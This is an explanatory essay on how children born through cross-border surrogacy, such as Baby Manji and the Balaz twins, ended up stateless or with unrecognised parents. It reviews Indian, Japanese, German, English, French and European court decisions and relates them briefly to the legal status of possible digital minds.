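# Stateless children of cross-border surrogacy, and what they suggest about digital minds made in one country and moved to another

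## How a child can be born without a nationality or a legal parent

In surrogacy, a woman, the surrogate, bears a child for the intended parents, who commission the pregnancy and plan to raise the child. Many intended parents go abroad because their own country forbids or limits surrogacy or because it costs less elsewhere. Some of the children born this way have had no nationality at all. The best known are Baby Manji, born in India for a Japanese couple, and the Balaz twins, born there for a German couple. Their statelessness was an unintended result of how two countries' ordinary rules on parentage and nationality combined.

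### Three possible mothers

In traditional surrogacy, the surrogate conceives with her own egg, so she is the child's genetic mother. In gestational surrogacy, the egg comes from the intended mother or a donor. A commercial surrogate earns a fee, while an altruistic one receives at most her expenses. Achmad (2018), in *Children's Rights in International Commercial Surrogacy*, sorted national laws into those that prohibit surrogacy, those that permit it within limits (for example, only altruistic surrogacy or only for medical need), and those that do not mention it. Legislators often wrote these laws with domestic surrogacy in mind.

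Gestational surrogacy can divide motherhood among three women: the genetic mother, who supplies the egg; the gestational mother, who gives birth; and the intended mother, who plans to raise the child. The Balaz twins had a different woman in each role. If there is also an intended father, a sperm donor, and a husband of the surrogate, six adults may have some claim to be a parent.

Each country decides under its own rules who a child's legal parents are, and countries give different weight to birth, genes, marriage and intention. The usual rule for motherhood is the Roman maxim *mater semper certa est* ("the mother is always certain"), under which the woman who gives birth is the mother. This caused little trouble when that woman had always supplied the egg too. Britain, Germany and Japan all apply the rule to surrogates. British intended parents have to ask a court after the birth for a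 parental order, which transfers parentage from the surrogate to them. Ukraine instead treats the intended parents as the legal parents, and Iliadou (2024), in *International Surrogacy and Stateless Children*, gives this kind of rule as a common reason for going abroad.

### Birthplace and descent

Most people get their nationality at birth, either from being born in a country's territory (birthplace citizenship, or *jus soli*) or from having a legal parent who already holds it (citizenship by descent, or *jus sanguinis*). Most countries mix the two. The United States gives its nationality to any child a surrogate bears there, so Achmad leaves American births out of her study of statelessness. India's Citizenship Act requires both birth in India and at least one parent who is an Indian citizen. A child with no Indian parent doesn't get citizenship by being born there, so India belongs with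 the descent countries here, as does Ukraine.

In a country that grants nationality by descent, officials check who a child's parents are in law, and a genetic link alone is not enough. Achmad quotes the German government telling the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the child-rights treaty, that a DNA test showing a German sperm donor to be the father would not make a child German. Parentage had to be established "in the legal sense". A German man's genetic child can therefore be left without German nationality if the law does not recognise him as the father.

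### What statelessness is, and three things it is not

Article 1 of the *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* (1954) defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". A child is therefore not stateless under this definition if even one country considers her a national. The University of Melbourne's *1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons*, a guide to the treaty, describes the definition as widely accepted customary law, which would bind countries that never joined. The guide also describes a looser category, the de facto stateless, who have a nationality but are abroad and cannot get their own country's protection. Iliadou uses a broad definition that includes both groups. The narrow definition is more useful for surrogacy because it separates four conditions that are easy to confuse: having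 no nationality, having no papers, having no recognised parent, and being stuck in a foreign country.

A child without a passport may still be a national of some country, and a stateless child may hold official papers. Article 27 of the 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons requires states to issue identity papers to stateless people in their territory who have no valid travel document, and Article 28 requires them to issue travel documents to those staying there lawfully. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, notes in its introduction to the treaty that this protection is no substitute for a nationality.

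Lacking a legal parent is a separate problem from lacking a nationality. The child of an American surrogate is American even if the intended parents' country refuses to treat them as the child's parents. Conversely, Achmad describes twins who were still stateless after they had legal parents and a home in Britain. The twins, known from the court record as X and Y, were born in Ukraine for a British couple. After they reached Britain, an English judge granted the couple a parental order but noted that the order did not itself confer citizenship.

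Samuel Ghilain, born in Ukraine in 2008 for a Belgian couple, was stuck there for more than two years, part of that time in an orphanage. The Volden twins, born in India for a Norwegian woman, waited over a year before Norway let them in. An entry visa does not give a child a nationality, and according to Achmad the twins were still stateless after they arrived.

### Two countries, four outcomes

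When a surrogate gives birth in one country for intended parents from another, the child's nationality and legal parentage depend mainly on how the birth country grants nationality and whether the intended parents' own country accepts them as the legal parents.

| | Intended parents' country accepts them as parents | Intended parents' country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Birth country grants nationality by birthplace | Child has the birth country's nationality, and usually the parents' too | Child has the birth country's nationality, but no recognised parents where she is going to live |
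| Birth country grants nationality only by descent | Child has the intended parents' nationality | Child is stateless, unless she can take the surrogate's nationality |

In the upper row, the child has a nationality whatever the other country decides. At worst, she has limping parentage, which is valid in one country but not recognised in another. A child in the lower left cell usually gets a nationality too, but some countries restrict citizenship by descent for children born abroad. Acceptance may also require a court order that comes months after the birth, which can leave her without a nationality until then.

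The lower right cell is the dangerous one, and the case of X and Y shows how a child can end up there. A Ukrainian surrogate carried the twins for a British couple, from embryos made with the husband's sperm and anonymous donors' eggs. Under British law the twins' parents were the surrogate and her husband, so Britain treated the twins as Ukrainian. Under Ukrainian law the parents were the British couple, so Ukraine did not treat them as Ukrainian. The judge, Mr Justice Hedley, called them "marooned stateless and parentless". It is hard to call either country's rule foolish. The twins would have been Ukrainian if both countries had used the British rule, and presumably British if both had used the Ukrainian one.

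A child in this position can still get the surrogate's nationality if the birth country regards her as the legal mother and counts her among its citizens. When the UN committee asked Germany how it kept such children from becoming stateless, the government replied that, as a rule, the child at least gets the citizenship of the mother, meaning the surrogate. Achmad objects that the Indian government, for one, did not regard the surrogate as the mother. The objection seems right, because Germany's view of who the mother is cannot give a child Indian citizenship.

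Sometimes the surrogate is also a foreigner in the country where she gives birth. From September 2014 Nepal allowed international surrogacy but barred Nepalese women from being surrogates, so women came from India and elsewhere to give birth there, until a Supreme Court decision stopped the practice a year later. Nepal grants nationality by descent, so the child could not get Nepalese nationality through a foreign surrogate, even if Nepal had regarded her as the mother. The child's position then depended on a third country. If the surrogate was Indian, it depended on whether India would treat her as the mother and give its nationality to a baby she bore in Nepal.

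The surrogate's marital status can matter as much as her nationality. Under British guidance that Achmad reports, the intended father has a chance of being the legal father from birth only if the surrogate is single. If she is married, the baby is not automatically eligible for British nationality. The outcome could therefore differ for the same couple at the same clinic, depending on whether their surrogate is married.

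A child can also end up stateless because nobody applies for citizenship on the child's behalf. Achmad recounts press reports of an Australian couple who had twins through an Indian surrogate and wanted only the girl. Australian officials warned them that the boy could be left stateless unless they applied for his citizenship, but they did not.

Nobody knows how many children belong in the lower right cell, because governments have collected little data on international surrogacy. Iliadou cites an argument that no child has stayed stateless permanently, since states have found some remedy each time. That argument rests on cases that reached a court, an embassy or a newspaper. She also notes that some parents may prefer to avoid the authorities' attention and never regularise the child's status, and those children would not be counted.

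### What the treaties require

The 1954 treaty mostly concerns the treatment of people who are already stateless. The *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* (1961) is meant to prevent statelessness. Its Article 1 obliges a member state to grant its nationality to a person born in its territory who would otherwise be stateless. This basic duty does not depend on who the parents are, so it applies even when parentage is disputed. A child who gains a nationality this way moves up a row in the table.

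It may move her slowly. A state can grant the nationality automatically at birth, or it can wait for an application and attach conditions:

- The period for applying may open as late as the age of eighteen, though it must then run until at least twenty-one.
- The state may demand habitual residence in its territory, up to five years immediately before the application and ten years in all.
- It may refuse a person with a conviction for a national security offence or a prison sentence of five years or more.
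- It may require that the person has always been stateless.

A country could therefore comply fully and still leave a child stateless until adulthood. The residence condition is especially hard to meet for children born through cross-border surrogacy, because the intended parents plan to take them to another country.

Article 1(3) provides a faster route for a child born in wedlock in the territory of a state whose nationality the mother holds. If otherwise stateless, the child acquires that nationality at birth. This could cover a child born to a married surrogate in her own country, but the article was drafted in 1961, before any woman could carry another woman's embryo, and it does not define "mother". Article 4, which covers people born outside the territory of any member state, has the same weakness because it depends on a parent's nationality. Achmad notes more generally that the clauses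 tied to a parent assume everyone agrees who the parent is. The treaty also binds only the countries that join it, and India has joined neither statelessness convention, as Verfassungsblog's *The Janus Face of Fetal Citizenship* (2023) observes.

India, like nearly every country, is bound by the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* of 1989. Under Article 7, the authorities must register a child straight after she is born. She is entitled from birth to have a name and to acquire a nationality and, where possible, to know her parents and have them look after her. States must implement these rights under their own law and their international obligations, especially where the child would otherwise be stateless.

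Article 7 gives a child the right to *acquire a* nationality, but it does not identify the country that must provide it. In a 2017 comment quoted by Iliadou, the Committee on the Rights of the Child and the committee on migrant workers accepted that states need not give nationality to every child born on their soil. But they said that states must take every appropriate measure, alone and together, to ensure that each child has a nationality at birth. They described one key measure as the birth country giving its nationality to a child who would otherwise be stateless. Enforcement consists mainly of states reporting to the Committee on the Rights of the Child every five years. Iliadou found that neither the Baby Manji case nor a comparable Belgian one discussed Article 7.

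Some Indian judges have since given it more weight. According to Verfassungsblog, the Kerala High Court read Article 7 as a duty not to render a child stateless, and the Madras High Court relied on it in a 2022 citizenship ruling. The Verfassungsblog article concludes that stateless children born in India can now claim citizenship. That is an optimistic reading of the Madras case, because the claimant was a Singaporean citizen born to former Indians.

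### Digital minds

All these rules presuppose a person to whom they apply. A digital mind is an artificial system, such as an advanced AI or an emulation of a brain, that could matter morally for its own sake. It is uncertain whether any exists. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in early 2025, defining a digital mind more narrowly as a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such a system is possible in principle, and 4.5% that people would have created one by 2025, 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already found digital minds likely or important. In a broader survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers gave median estimates of 1% that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024 and 25% that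 one would by 2034.

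## Baby Manji and the Balaz twins: what happened and what the courts decided

Both pregnancies began under the same doctor, Nayna Patel, in Anand, a small city in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the births were less than seven months apart. India had no surrogacy statute then, only voluntary guidelines for clinics. The Balaz twins are older, but the courts decided Manji's case first, and the judges who later heard the twins' case discussed hers.

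### Baby Manji

Kari Points's Duke University case study, *Commercial Surrogacy and Fertility Tourism in India*, draws on nearly a hundred news articles, which she warns often gave conflicting details. In November 2007 Ikufumi and Yuki Yamada, a married couple from Japan, signed a surrogacy contract with Pritiben Mehta, a married Indian woman with children. The clinic's staff made an embryo from Ikufumi's sperm and an anonymous donor's egg. Mehta received a house worth 325,000 rupees (about $6,800), 50,000 rupees in cash and a monthly allowance of 5,000 rupees, and she signed away all rights to the baby. Under the contract, Ikufumi would care for the child if the couple separated.

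They divorced in June 2008, and Manji was born on 25 July. Yuki didn't want the baby, whom she considered unrelated to her biologically, genetically and legally. Ikufumi wanted to take her and flew to India alone. The separation clause was a sensible precaution, and he was ready to honour it, but he also needed help from an embassy and a registrar, and a private contract doesn't bind either.

The Japanese embassy refused Manji a passport and a visa because under Japanese law her mother was the Indian woman who had borne her. Ikufumi then turned to the Indian authorities. Since Indian law did not address commercial surrogacy, Points explains, it looked for a time as though he would have to adopt his genetic daughter. But he was now single, and single men could not adopt girls, a rule Points attributes to the Guardians and Wards Act of 1890. Dr Patel told reporters that a biological father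 had no need to adopt, but the hospital still would not let Manji leave with Ikufumi.

He also tried for an Indian passport, which required a birth certificate naming a mother and a father. The registrar did not know whether to name Yuki Yamada, Mehta or the egg donor as the mother, so the Anand council refused the certificate and referred the matter to the national government. National officials refused a passport because the father was Japanese and nobody could say whether the mother counted as Indian. Ikufumi hired Indira Jaisingh, a senior Supreme Court lawyer, who appealed to the government. On 8 August the council relented and issued a certificate that named only the father.

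### Japan's birth-mother rule

The embassy's position matched a ruling by the Supreme Court of Japan sixteen months earlier. Japan had no statute on surrogacy either, though according to Spaulding's *Surrogacy and Japan*, the country's society of obstetricians and gynaecologists banned the practice and many infertile couples went abroad. One such couple was Aki Mukai, a television celebrity, and Nobuhiko Takada, a former professional wrestler. The ruling, *2006 (Kyo) 47* of 23 March 2007, concerned their twins.

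Mukai had a hysterectomy in 2000 because of cervical cancer. Her doctors moved her ovaries out of the path of the radiation so that another woman might later carry a child from her eggs. Two attempts with one surrogate failed, but in 2003 another surrogate, in Nevada, gave birth to twins conceived from Mukai's eggs and Takada's sperm. A Nevada court declared the couple the natural parents. When they came home, their Tokyo ward refused to register the births because Mukai had not given birth.

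The Tokyo High Court sided with the couple in 2006, concluding that Japan could accept the Nevada judgment. It observed that Japanese law would not treat the couple as the parents and Nevada law would not treat the surrogate and her husband as the parents, so the twins would have no legal parents. It also considered that the couple were the genetic parents and had no other way to have a genetic child, and that the surrogate had volunteered for modest pay and did not want to raise the twins.

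The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It held that a foreign judgment establishing a parent-child relationship that the Civil Code does not allow is contrary to Japanese public policy and has no effect in Japan. It also held that a child's mother is the woman who conceived and delivered the child, even if the egg came from someone else. The judges admitted that the Code's drafters had never imagined such a case, but they reasoned that parentage underlies so much else in a person's life that courts must decide it by clear, uniform criteria. In a concurring opinion, Justices Tsuno and Furuta worried that if motherhood depended on whether a particular surrogacy contract was valid, some children born by the same process would be their intended mothers' natural children and others would not.

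That is a reasonable argument for a clear rule, but not obviously for this one, since a rule that always named the intended mother would be just as uniform. The judges wanted the legislature to make that kind of choice, and to do so promptly. In the meantime, three of them saw room for a special adoption, a Japanese procedure in which the adopters legally replace the birth parents.

As a result, the twins did not have Japanese nationality, according to The Japan Times' *Top court no registry for pair born to surrogate* (2007). They had American nationality because they were born in the United States, but Manji, born in India, had no such nationality to rely on.

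### The trafficking petition and the Supreme Court of India

The day after Manji was born, bombs killed 49 people in Ahmedabad. A family friend arranged for her to be moved, and by August she was in a hospital in Jaipur, some 400 miles from her birthplace. Ikufumi had gone home because his visa had run out, and his mother, Emiko, who was in her seventies and spoke only Japanese, had come to look after the baby.

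Then Satya, a child-welfare group in Jaipur, filed a habeas corpus petition in the Rajasthan High Court, demanding that whoever was holding Manji bring her before a judge. Satya accused Dr Patel of running a child-trafficking racket that exploited the lack of a surrogacy law. It argued that Manji had been abandoned, that Ikufumi should not be able to claim her while the law left her parentage unclear, and that Satya should have custody. Emiko took the matter to the Supreme Court of India, which suspended the order to produce the child and gave Emiko temporary custody.

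Justice Arijit Pasayat gave the final judgment in *Baby Manji Yamada Versus Union of India & Anr* on 29 September 2008. Most of its thirteen pages quote a child-rights statute or explain surrogacy. Pasayat declined to rule on whether Satya had standing to sue. A 2005 statute provided for commissions for the protection of child rights, and he said that any action was for the commission to take. He directed anyone with a grievance to complain there, which nobody had yet done. He recorded a promise from the government's lawyer that officials would decide on the passport within four weeks of receiving a full application, then closed all High Court proceedings on the matter.

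He did not rule on who Manji's mother was, whether Ikufumi was her legal father, or whether the baby was Indian. The words "citizenship" and "nationality" do not appear in the judgment.

Pasayat also calls Yuki Yamada the "biological mother", which conflicts with Points's account of an anonymous egg donor. Points is probably right, because the Gujarat judges who discussed the case a year later also wrote of an anonymous donor, and Pasayat was repeating what the parties had stated, which he didn't need to test. The mistake, if it was one, changed nothing for Manji, because the Japanese court had held that Mukai was not the legal mother of her twins even though she was their genetic mother.

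In October the regional passport office in Rajasthan issued Manji an identity certificate, the first India had given to a child born there to a surrogate. It listed no nationality, mother or religion, and was valid only for travel to Japan. On 27 October the Japanese embassy granted her a one-year visa on humanitarian grounds, and within a week she and her grandmother flew to Osaka. Japanese officials said she could become a citizen once Ikufumi recognised his paternity or adopted her. Nearly a year after the birth, Points had found no evidence that Manji's status in Japan had changed.

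### The Balaz twins

Jan Balaz and his wife, Susanne Lohle, were Germans working in Britain. Lohle could neither carry a pregnancy nor produce eggs, so the clinic used an egg from an anonymous Indian donor and Balaz's sperm. The surrogate, Marthaben Khristi, was also Indian. She gave birth to two boys, Nikolas and Leonard, on 4 January 2008.

The Anand authorities first named Lohle as the mother on the birth certificates and later replaced her with Khristi. Balaz applied for Indian passports for the boys, naming himself as the father and Khristi as the mother, and the passport office issued them. In May 2008 the office asked for the passports back while the Gujarat High Court considered the boys' citizenship, and Balaz surrendered them.

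Balaz then asked the court to order the return of the boys' Indian passports so that he could take them to Germany and apply there for German citizenship. The government replied that the boys were not Indian. It argued that a surrogate could not count as a mother, that the parents were both German, and that India had not yet legalised surrogacy. It offered an identity certificate instead, as it had for Manji. The certificate would still have named the surrogate as the mother.

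### How the Gujarat High Court made them Indian

Chief Justice K. S. Radhakrishnan, who gave the High Court's judgment in November 2009, found no Indian precedent to follow. He described Manji's case in some detail, but noted that the Supreme Court had not addressed the questions he faced. He had to apply Section 3(1)(c)(ii) of the Citizenship Act, which makes a person born in India a citizen if one parent is Indian and the other is not an illegal migrant. Nobody disputed that the boys were born in India, so the case depended on whether they had an Indian parent, and therefore on who their mother was.

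Radhakrishnan held that without legislation he could not treat Lohle as the children's legal mother, because she had not supplied the egg, conceived them or given birth to them. He also held that providing an egg does not make a woman the natural mother, since the child does not develop in her womb. The egg donor had a constitutional right to privacy, so nobody could force her to reveal who she was.

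That left Khristi, who had carried the boys to term and nourished them through the umbilical cord, and who was the only one of the two Indian women they could ever know. "In the absence of any legislation to the contrary", the judges were "more inclined" to recognise her as the natural mother, and they noted that Japan took the same view. Radhakrishnan added that she had "blood relations" with the children. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that a surrogate of this kind is not biologically related to the baby, but the argument from pregnancy and birth does not depend on that claim.

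He then reasoned that the boys would still have an Indian parent if the egg donor were the real mother, because the High Court had heard that she was Indian too. It also did not matter that Balaz had married neither woman, because the section does not require the child to be legitimate.

Radhakrishnan turned last to the wording of the section, which covers "every person born in India". He wrote that "Person means a natural person", and cited an American abortion case, *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989), to show that the word refers to a human being after birth and not to a foetus. For "born" he used a legal dictionary, which defines it as "being delivered or expelled" from the mother's body. These definitions mattered little in a case about two healthy boys of nearly two, but they would be a serious obstacle for a claimant that did not come from a mother's body, such as a digital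 mind.

The boys were therefore Indian citizens by birth, and the government could not refuse them passports for being foreigners. The High Court considered an identity certificate no substitute for a passport, because it serves to establish who someone is, and the boys' identity was already clear.

Radhakrishnan wrote that he had "no other go" under the existing law, and he urged the legislature to deal with surrogacy as a whole. He listed questions for it to settle, including whether children born to surrogates are citizens by birth, which he had just decided for the twins.

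The kind of law Parliament chose mattered. The judgment records that India's Law Commission had recommended treating a surrogate's child as the legitimate child of the commissioning parents, with only their names on the birth certificate. Such a law would have helped families like the Balazes establish parentage in India. But if it had been in force in January 2008, the boys' only parents in Indian law would have been two Germans, which would have closed the High Court's route to Indian citizenship. The twins would have been in much the same position as the Ukrainian-born twins X and Y.

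### The stay, the visas and the question of adoption

The boys' Indian citizenship lasted only a short time. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court suspended the High Court's order while the appeal was pending. The government had argued that granting passports would amount to granting citizenship. According to the Indian newspaper DNA, the judges said they would decide later, "if needed", whether a child with an Indian surrogate and a foreign genetic father was entitled to a passport.

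The judges wanted the boys to be able to travel. The Deccan Herald reported that a bench under Justice G. S. Singhvi told the Home Ministry to issue travel documents within 48 hours. The couple were to take these to the German embassy and return to court on 15 December if the embassy refused. According to the same report, the couple objected to passports that named Khristi as the mother because they feared she would gain a claim on their property. This is hard to believe as reported, because Balaz had named her himself in the passport applications, and his lawyer was asking the court at that very hearing to hand the passports over.

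The travel documents were not enough to get the boys into Germany. In March 2010 the German ambassador, Thomas Matussek, gave his government's view in *Twins born to a surrogate mother are stateless* (2010), a report by the German broadcaster DW. He called the boys "two little Indians" who had done nothing wrong, but said the law forbade him to make them German automatically. He said surrogacy was incompatible with the German constitution's idea of human dignity. DW did not name the family, but its account of two-year-old twins from Gujarat with a case before the Supreme Court fits the Balazes. The father had not left India since the birth, and his visa was about to expire. His wife had gone back to Germany to earn money. He said they had understood Germany's ban on surrogacy to apply only inside Germany.

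Germany relented later in 2010. DNA's *Germany allows couple to bring surrogate kids home* reported that Germany had "reluctantly" granted the twins visas and that the Indian government had eased their departure. India's Supreme Court wished the boys luck.

Adoption came up in the negotiations, but there is no good evidence that it was part of the solution. The government's lawyer, Gopal Subramanium, had told the court that under the rules the couple could adopt a child only if its biological parents had abandoned it. The twins' biological father had spent two years refusing to leave without them. Indian law also did not provide for foreigners to adopt a surrogate's child. The government offered to consider the couple's request as a special case, on condition that nobody treat it as a precedent. DNA does not report that an adoption followed, and it attributes the family's departure to the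 visas and to Indian cooperation.

### Why a German genetic father did not make a German child

Nobody doubted that Balaz, a German, was the twins' genetic father, but a Berlin court explained in a 2011 case about another child why that was not enough. The Local's *Surrogate children have no right to German passport, court rules* (2011) reports that a German man and his wife had asked the embassy in India for a passport for a newborn. The birth certificate listed them both as parents, but it gave the place of birth as an agency that specialised in surrogacy, and the embassy refused. The court upheld the refusal. It said that under both German and Indian law the surrogate's husband is the child's legal father, so the genetic father's citizenship was irrelevant, and that doubt about the child's nationality was reason enough to withhold a passport.

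The court may have been too confident about India. Mehta was married, yet the Anand council had put Ikufumi Yamada on Manji's birth certificate. But German officials were applying German rules, which were fairly clear. *Leihmutterschaft* ("Surrogacy", 2019), a German information sheet, sets them out. An intended father can become the legal father by formally acknowledging paternity with the surrogate's consent, but only if the child has no legal father already. If the surrogate is married, her husband is the legal father. An intended mother cannot become the legal mother through the surrogacy contract or by having her name on a foreign birth certificate. Whether Balaz could have acknowledged paternity depends on whether Khristi was married, which the Gujarat judgment doesn't mention.

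Cologne's administrative court explained the reasoning at greater length in *IPRspr 2013-118* (VG Köln, 2013). A surrogate in Mumbai had borne a boy in 2010 for a German man who lived in Israel with his male partner. Israel let the boy in, and a family court in Tel Aviv found from tissue tests that the German was the biological father. The boy's side then asked Germany to certify him as a German national. The Cologne judges were willing to apply either German law or the law of Israel, where he lived, whichever was better for him, but they concluded that the man was not his legal father under either. They noted that nobody disputed the genetics, and that the legal consequences were a question of law, which evidence could not prove. They also gave no weight to Israel's decision to admit the boy, because letting him in so that somebody could look after him implied nothing about who his legal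 father was.

That was a first-instance judgment, and the case went on to appeal. German courts have since become more generous. Roelke's *Leihmutterschaft und Kinderrechte* describes a series of decisions in favour of intended fathers who were also the genetic fathers, followed by a 2020 ruling in which a Berlin appeal court did not require a genetic link.

### Missing rules and incompatible rules

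Manji's difficulties came mainly from a lack of rules. Japan clearly regarded Mehta as her mother, but Indian officials had no settled answer. The registrar didn't know which woman to record, the passport office didn't know whether the mother was Indian, and the judge who might have told them referred everyone to a commission. The divorce made this worse because the intended mother was no longer involved, which ruled out an ordinary adoption by a couple.

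In the twins' case the two governments took incompatible positions. Germany said that Khristi was the mother and the boys were Indian, and the Indian government denied both claims. India's denial was a position in litigation rather than a rule in any statute, so the gap in Indian law remained. The Gujarat High Court would have ended the conflict by adopting the rule that Germany already used. Its reasoning would very likely have made Manji Indian as well, through Mehta. The fallback argument about the egg donor would have been weaker in Manji's case, because one newspaper described her donor as Nepali.

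Indian citizenship would not have brought either family home by itself. Indian citizens need visas for Germany and Japan, and the twins would still have depended on the embassy that kept turning them away. But they would have had a nationality while they waited, and a country that could not expel them. Instead, the twins and Manji got permission to travel, which officials in two countries granted at their discretion. Manji waited about three months for hers, and the twins waited more than two years. Both families still had to sort out the children's nationality and legal parentage after they arrived.

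India's Supreme Court did not settle the citizenship of children born to surrogates in either case, though people often say it did. The confusion probably comes partly from the Manji judgment, in which Pasayat remarks that commercial surrogacy is legal in several countries, including India. Newspapers took this as a ruling, and Points cites a Straits Times headline from October 2008 that began "OK to Rent Womb in India". But the remark comes in a passage explaining what commercial surrogacy is, and it has nothing to do with nationality. The Gujarat High Court did declare surrogate children Indian, but the Supreme Court suspended that order soon afterwards. When the twins left in 2010, the Supreme Court judges were still hoping that Parliament would pass a law to clarify the citizenship of children like them. India later dealt with the problem by closing surrogacy to foreigners instead.

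## When one country refuses a parentage that another has granted

The Balaz twins had no nationality, and Germany and India disagreed about who their mother was. Other children of cross-border surrogacy have had only the second problem, known as limping parentage, in which one country does not recognise the legal parents established in another. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border legal disputes, also uses the term when two countries connected with a family recognise different parents. In *WG on Parentage / Surrogacy* (2025), an HCCH working group explained that countries have different rules on who counts as a parent, whose courts may decide the matter, which law those courts should apply, and when to accept a decision made elsewhere.

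Valentina and Fiorella Mennesson had limping parentage but were not stateless. A surrogate in California gave birth to them in October 2000 for a French couple, Dominique and Sylvie Mennesson, using Dominique's sperm and a donor's egg. The twins had American passports and were living in France by the end of November. But according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Mennesson v. France* (2014), the French courts eventually held that neither adult was the twins' parent in French law. The couple had to produce the American birth certificates with a sworn translation whenever they needed to prove parentage, for social security or the school canteen. The twins could inherit only if a will named them, and would then pay death duties as strangers. They had not obtained French nationality, and it was unclear what would happen to Sylvie's position if Dominique died or the couple separated.

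The Mennesson twins avoided statelessness because being born in the United States made them citizens. X and Y, the twins born in Ukraine for a British couple, did not get citizenship from their place of birth.

### How a court decides whether to accept a foreign parentage

A court in the receiving country may have to settle three things: which country's law determines who the parents are, whether a foreign judgment or birth certificate has already established this, and whether accepting that answer would conflict with the court's own basic principles. Judges don't always take these in that order. If they recognise a foreign judgment, they usually don't need to choose which country's law applies.

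To choose which country's law applies, judges look for a connecting factor, such as where the family lives or its members' nationality. The choice mattered to the British couple with the Ukrainian surrogate. In *Re X & Y (Foreign Surrogacy)*, Mr Justice Hedley (2008) explained that the English statute made a married surrogate's husband the father unless he had not consented to the treatment. He then had to agree to the parental order, and no judge could override a refusal, however unreasonable. The couple argued that an English statute should not make a man in Ukraine a father when Ukrainian law did not regard him as one. Hedley disagreed and applied English law to every part of the case, because the couple were domiciled in England and were applying under an English Act. The husband's agreement was therefore required, but he had already given it.

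Surrogacy makes some connecting factors circular. In France, the law of the mother's country governs parentage, so when the dispute is about who the mother is, a court has to settle it before it knows which law to apply. The French government told the European Court of Human Rights that the surrogate was the mother for this purpose, so American law applied. The Mennessons replied that France had recognised no mother, so the twins' own national law applied, which was also American. Both arguments led to a law under which the Mennessons were the parents, but this did not help the family because the French courts had already rejected the Californian judgment on other grounds.

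Italian courts decide parentage under the child's national law at the time of birth. They could not apply this rule to the boy in *Paradiso and Campanelli v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. He was born to a surrogate in Moscow, and because his genetic parents were unknown, the courts could not establish his nationality. They treated him as a foreign child in Italy and applied Italian law.

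A foreign judgment helps intended parents more than a birth certificate does. Ruling on the Mennessons' case in 2010, the Paris Court of Appeal listed three conditions for recognising a judgment when no treaty applies: the foreign court must have had a sufficient connection with the case, the judgment must be compatible with French international public policy, and nobody must have used it to get round the law. A certificate is only a record, and authenticating it does not confirm that its contents are true. The boy's Russian certificate carried an apostille, the stamp countries use to authenticate one another's documents under a 1961 treaty, but an apostille confirms only the signature, the signatory's capacity and the seal.

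The Mennessons lost in France on the second condition, the public policy exception. They had relied on a French doctrine that judges should object less to a right already acquired abroad than to the same right claimed for the first time at home. In 2011 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, rejected their argument. It held that civil status is inalienable, so nobody can transfer parentage by contract, and that the Californian judgment had given effect to a contract meant to do that. The Supreme Court of Japan had used the same exception to reject the Nevada judgment in the Mukai case.

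The Court of Cassation's advocate-general, a senior lawyer who advises the judges, had recommended the opposite. He argued that if refusing to register the twins' birth certificates made no real difference to the family, then registration was a formality and could hardly undermine the basic principles of French law. If the refusal seriously disrupted the family's life, then the right to family life should override public policy. It's a good argument, but it overlooks a third possibility, that a refusal might be a tolerable nuisance for one family and still discourage others from doing the same.

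### Judges faced with a child who is already there

The difficulty in *Re X & Y* was the payment to the surrogate; Hedley had no foreign judgment to recognise or reject. English law forbade him to make a parental order if she had received more than reasonable expenses, unless he authorised the payment. The couple had paid her €235 a month and another €25,000 after the birth. This was legal in Ukraine, but it was clearly more than expenses, since she meant to put some of it towards a flat.

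Hedley asked whether the sum was out of proportion to reasonable expenses, whether the couple had dealt with the surrogate in good faith, and whether they had tried to defraud the authorities. The answers favoured the couple, so he authorised the payments, though he was plainly unhappy about it. Parliament was entitled to legislate against commercial surrogacy and to expect judges to apply its policy, but the full force of that policy would fall on a child who could not understand it. He found it "almost impossible to imagine" a case in which refusing the order at that late stage would not gravely harm the child. If the country wanted to uphold its policy, he thought, it would have to act much earlier, and the border was more or less the last chance.

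In 2008 Mr Justice Hedley treated the child's welfare as important but not paramount. By December 2010 the rules had changed, and in *In re L (A Minor) (Commercial Surrogacy)* he held that welfare was now the paramount consideration. A judge who thought a parental order would be good for the child could withhold it only in "the clearest case of the abuse of public policy".

The European Court of Human Rights approaches the same problem through Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with either if it acts under a law, has a legitimate aim, and goes no further than that aim justifies. Where European countries disagree on a moral question, the court gives each state more leeway, or a wider "margin of appreciation".

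European countries disagreed about surrogacy. For the Mennesson case, the European Court of Human Rights surveyed 35 countries other than France. Surrogacy was expressly legal in seven and seemed to be tolerated in four more. Intended parents could get a foreign surrogacy recognised in thirteen countries, and apparently in another eleven. So at least thirteen countries that did not clearly allow surrogacy at home seemed willing to recognise it when it took place abroad, sometimes only for a genetic father.

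The judges accepted that France could try to protect children and surrogates by deterring its citizens from going abroad for methods it banned at home. They also found no breach of the family's right to family life, because the four Mennessons lived together much as other families did and had overcome the practical difficulties. But they held unanimously that France had breached the twins' right to private life, which covers a person's identity, including legal parentage. France knew that another country had identified the girls as the Mennessons' children, yet it denied them that status in its own law. Above all, it had blocked every route by which Dominique, their genetic father, could become their legal father, including acknowledgment and adoption.

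Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more generous six months later, in December 2014. Two men in a registered partnership had a child through a surrogate in California, using sperm from one of them, and a Californian court had declared both men the parents. The Federal Court recognised that judgment for both. It considered that the child was not responsible for the circumstances of the birth, and that a refusal would assign the child a mother, the surrogate, who did not want the role and had no parental duties under her own country's law. The judges limited this to cases in which at least one intended parent is a genetic parent and the surrogate is not. The couple also had a court judgment to present, whereas the British couple had come home from Ukraine with a birth certificate.

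### The argument from accomplished fact

The English, French and German cases have a common line of reasoning, which can be set out in steps:

1. A country may ban surrogacy and try to discourage its citizens from going abroad for it.
2. By the time a court hears the case, the child exists and the intended parents are raising her.
3. If the court refuses to recognise them as her parents, much of the harm falls on her.
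4. The child's interests take priority over deterring or punishing the adults.
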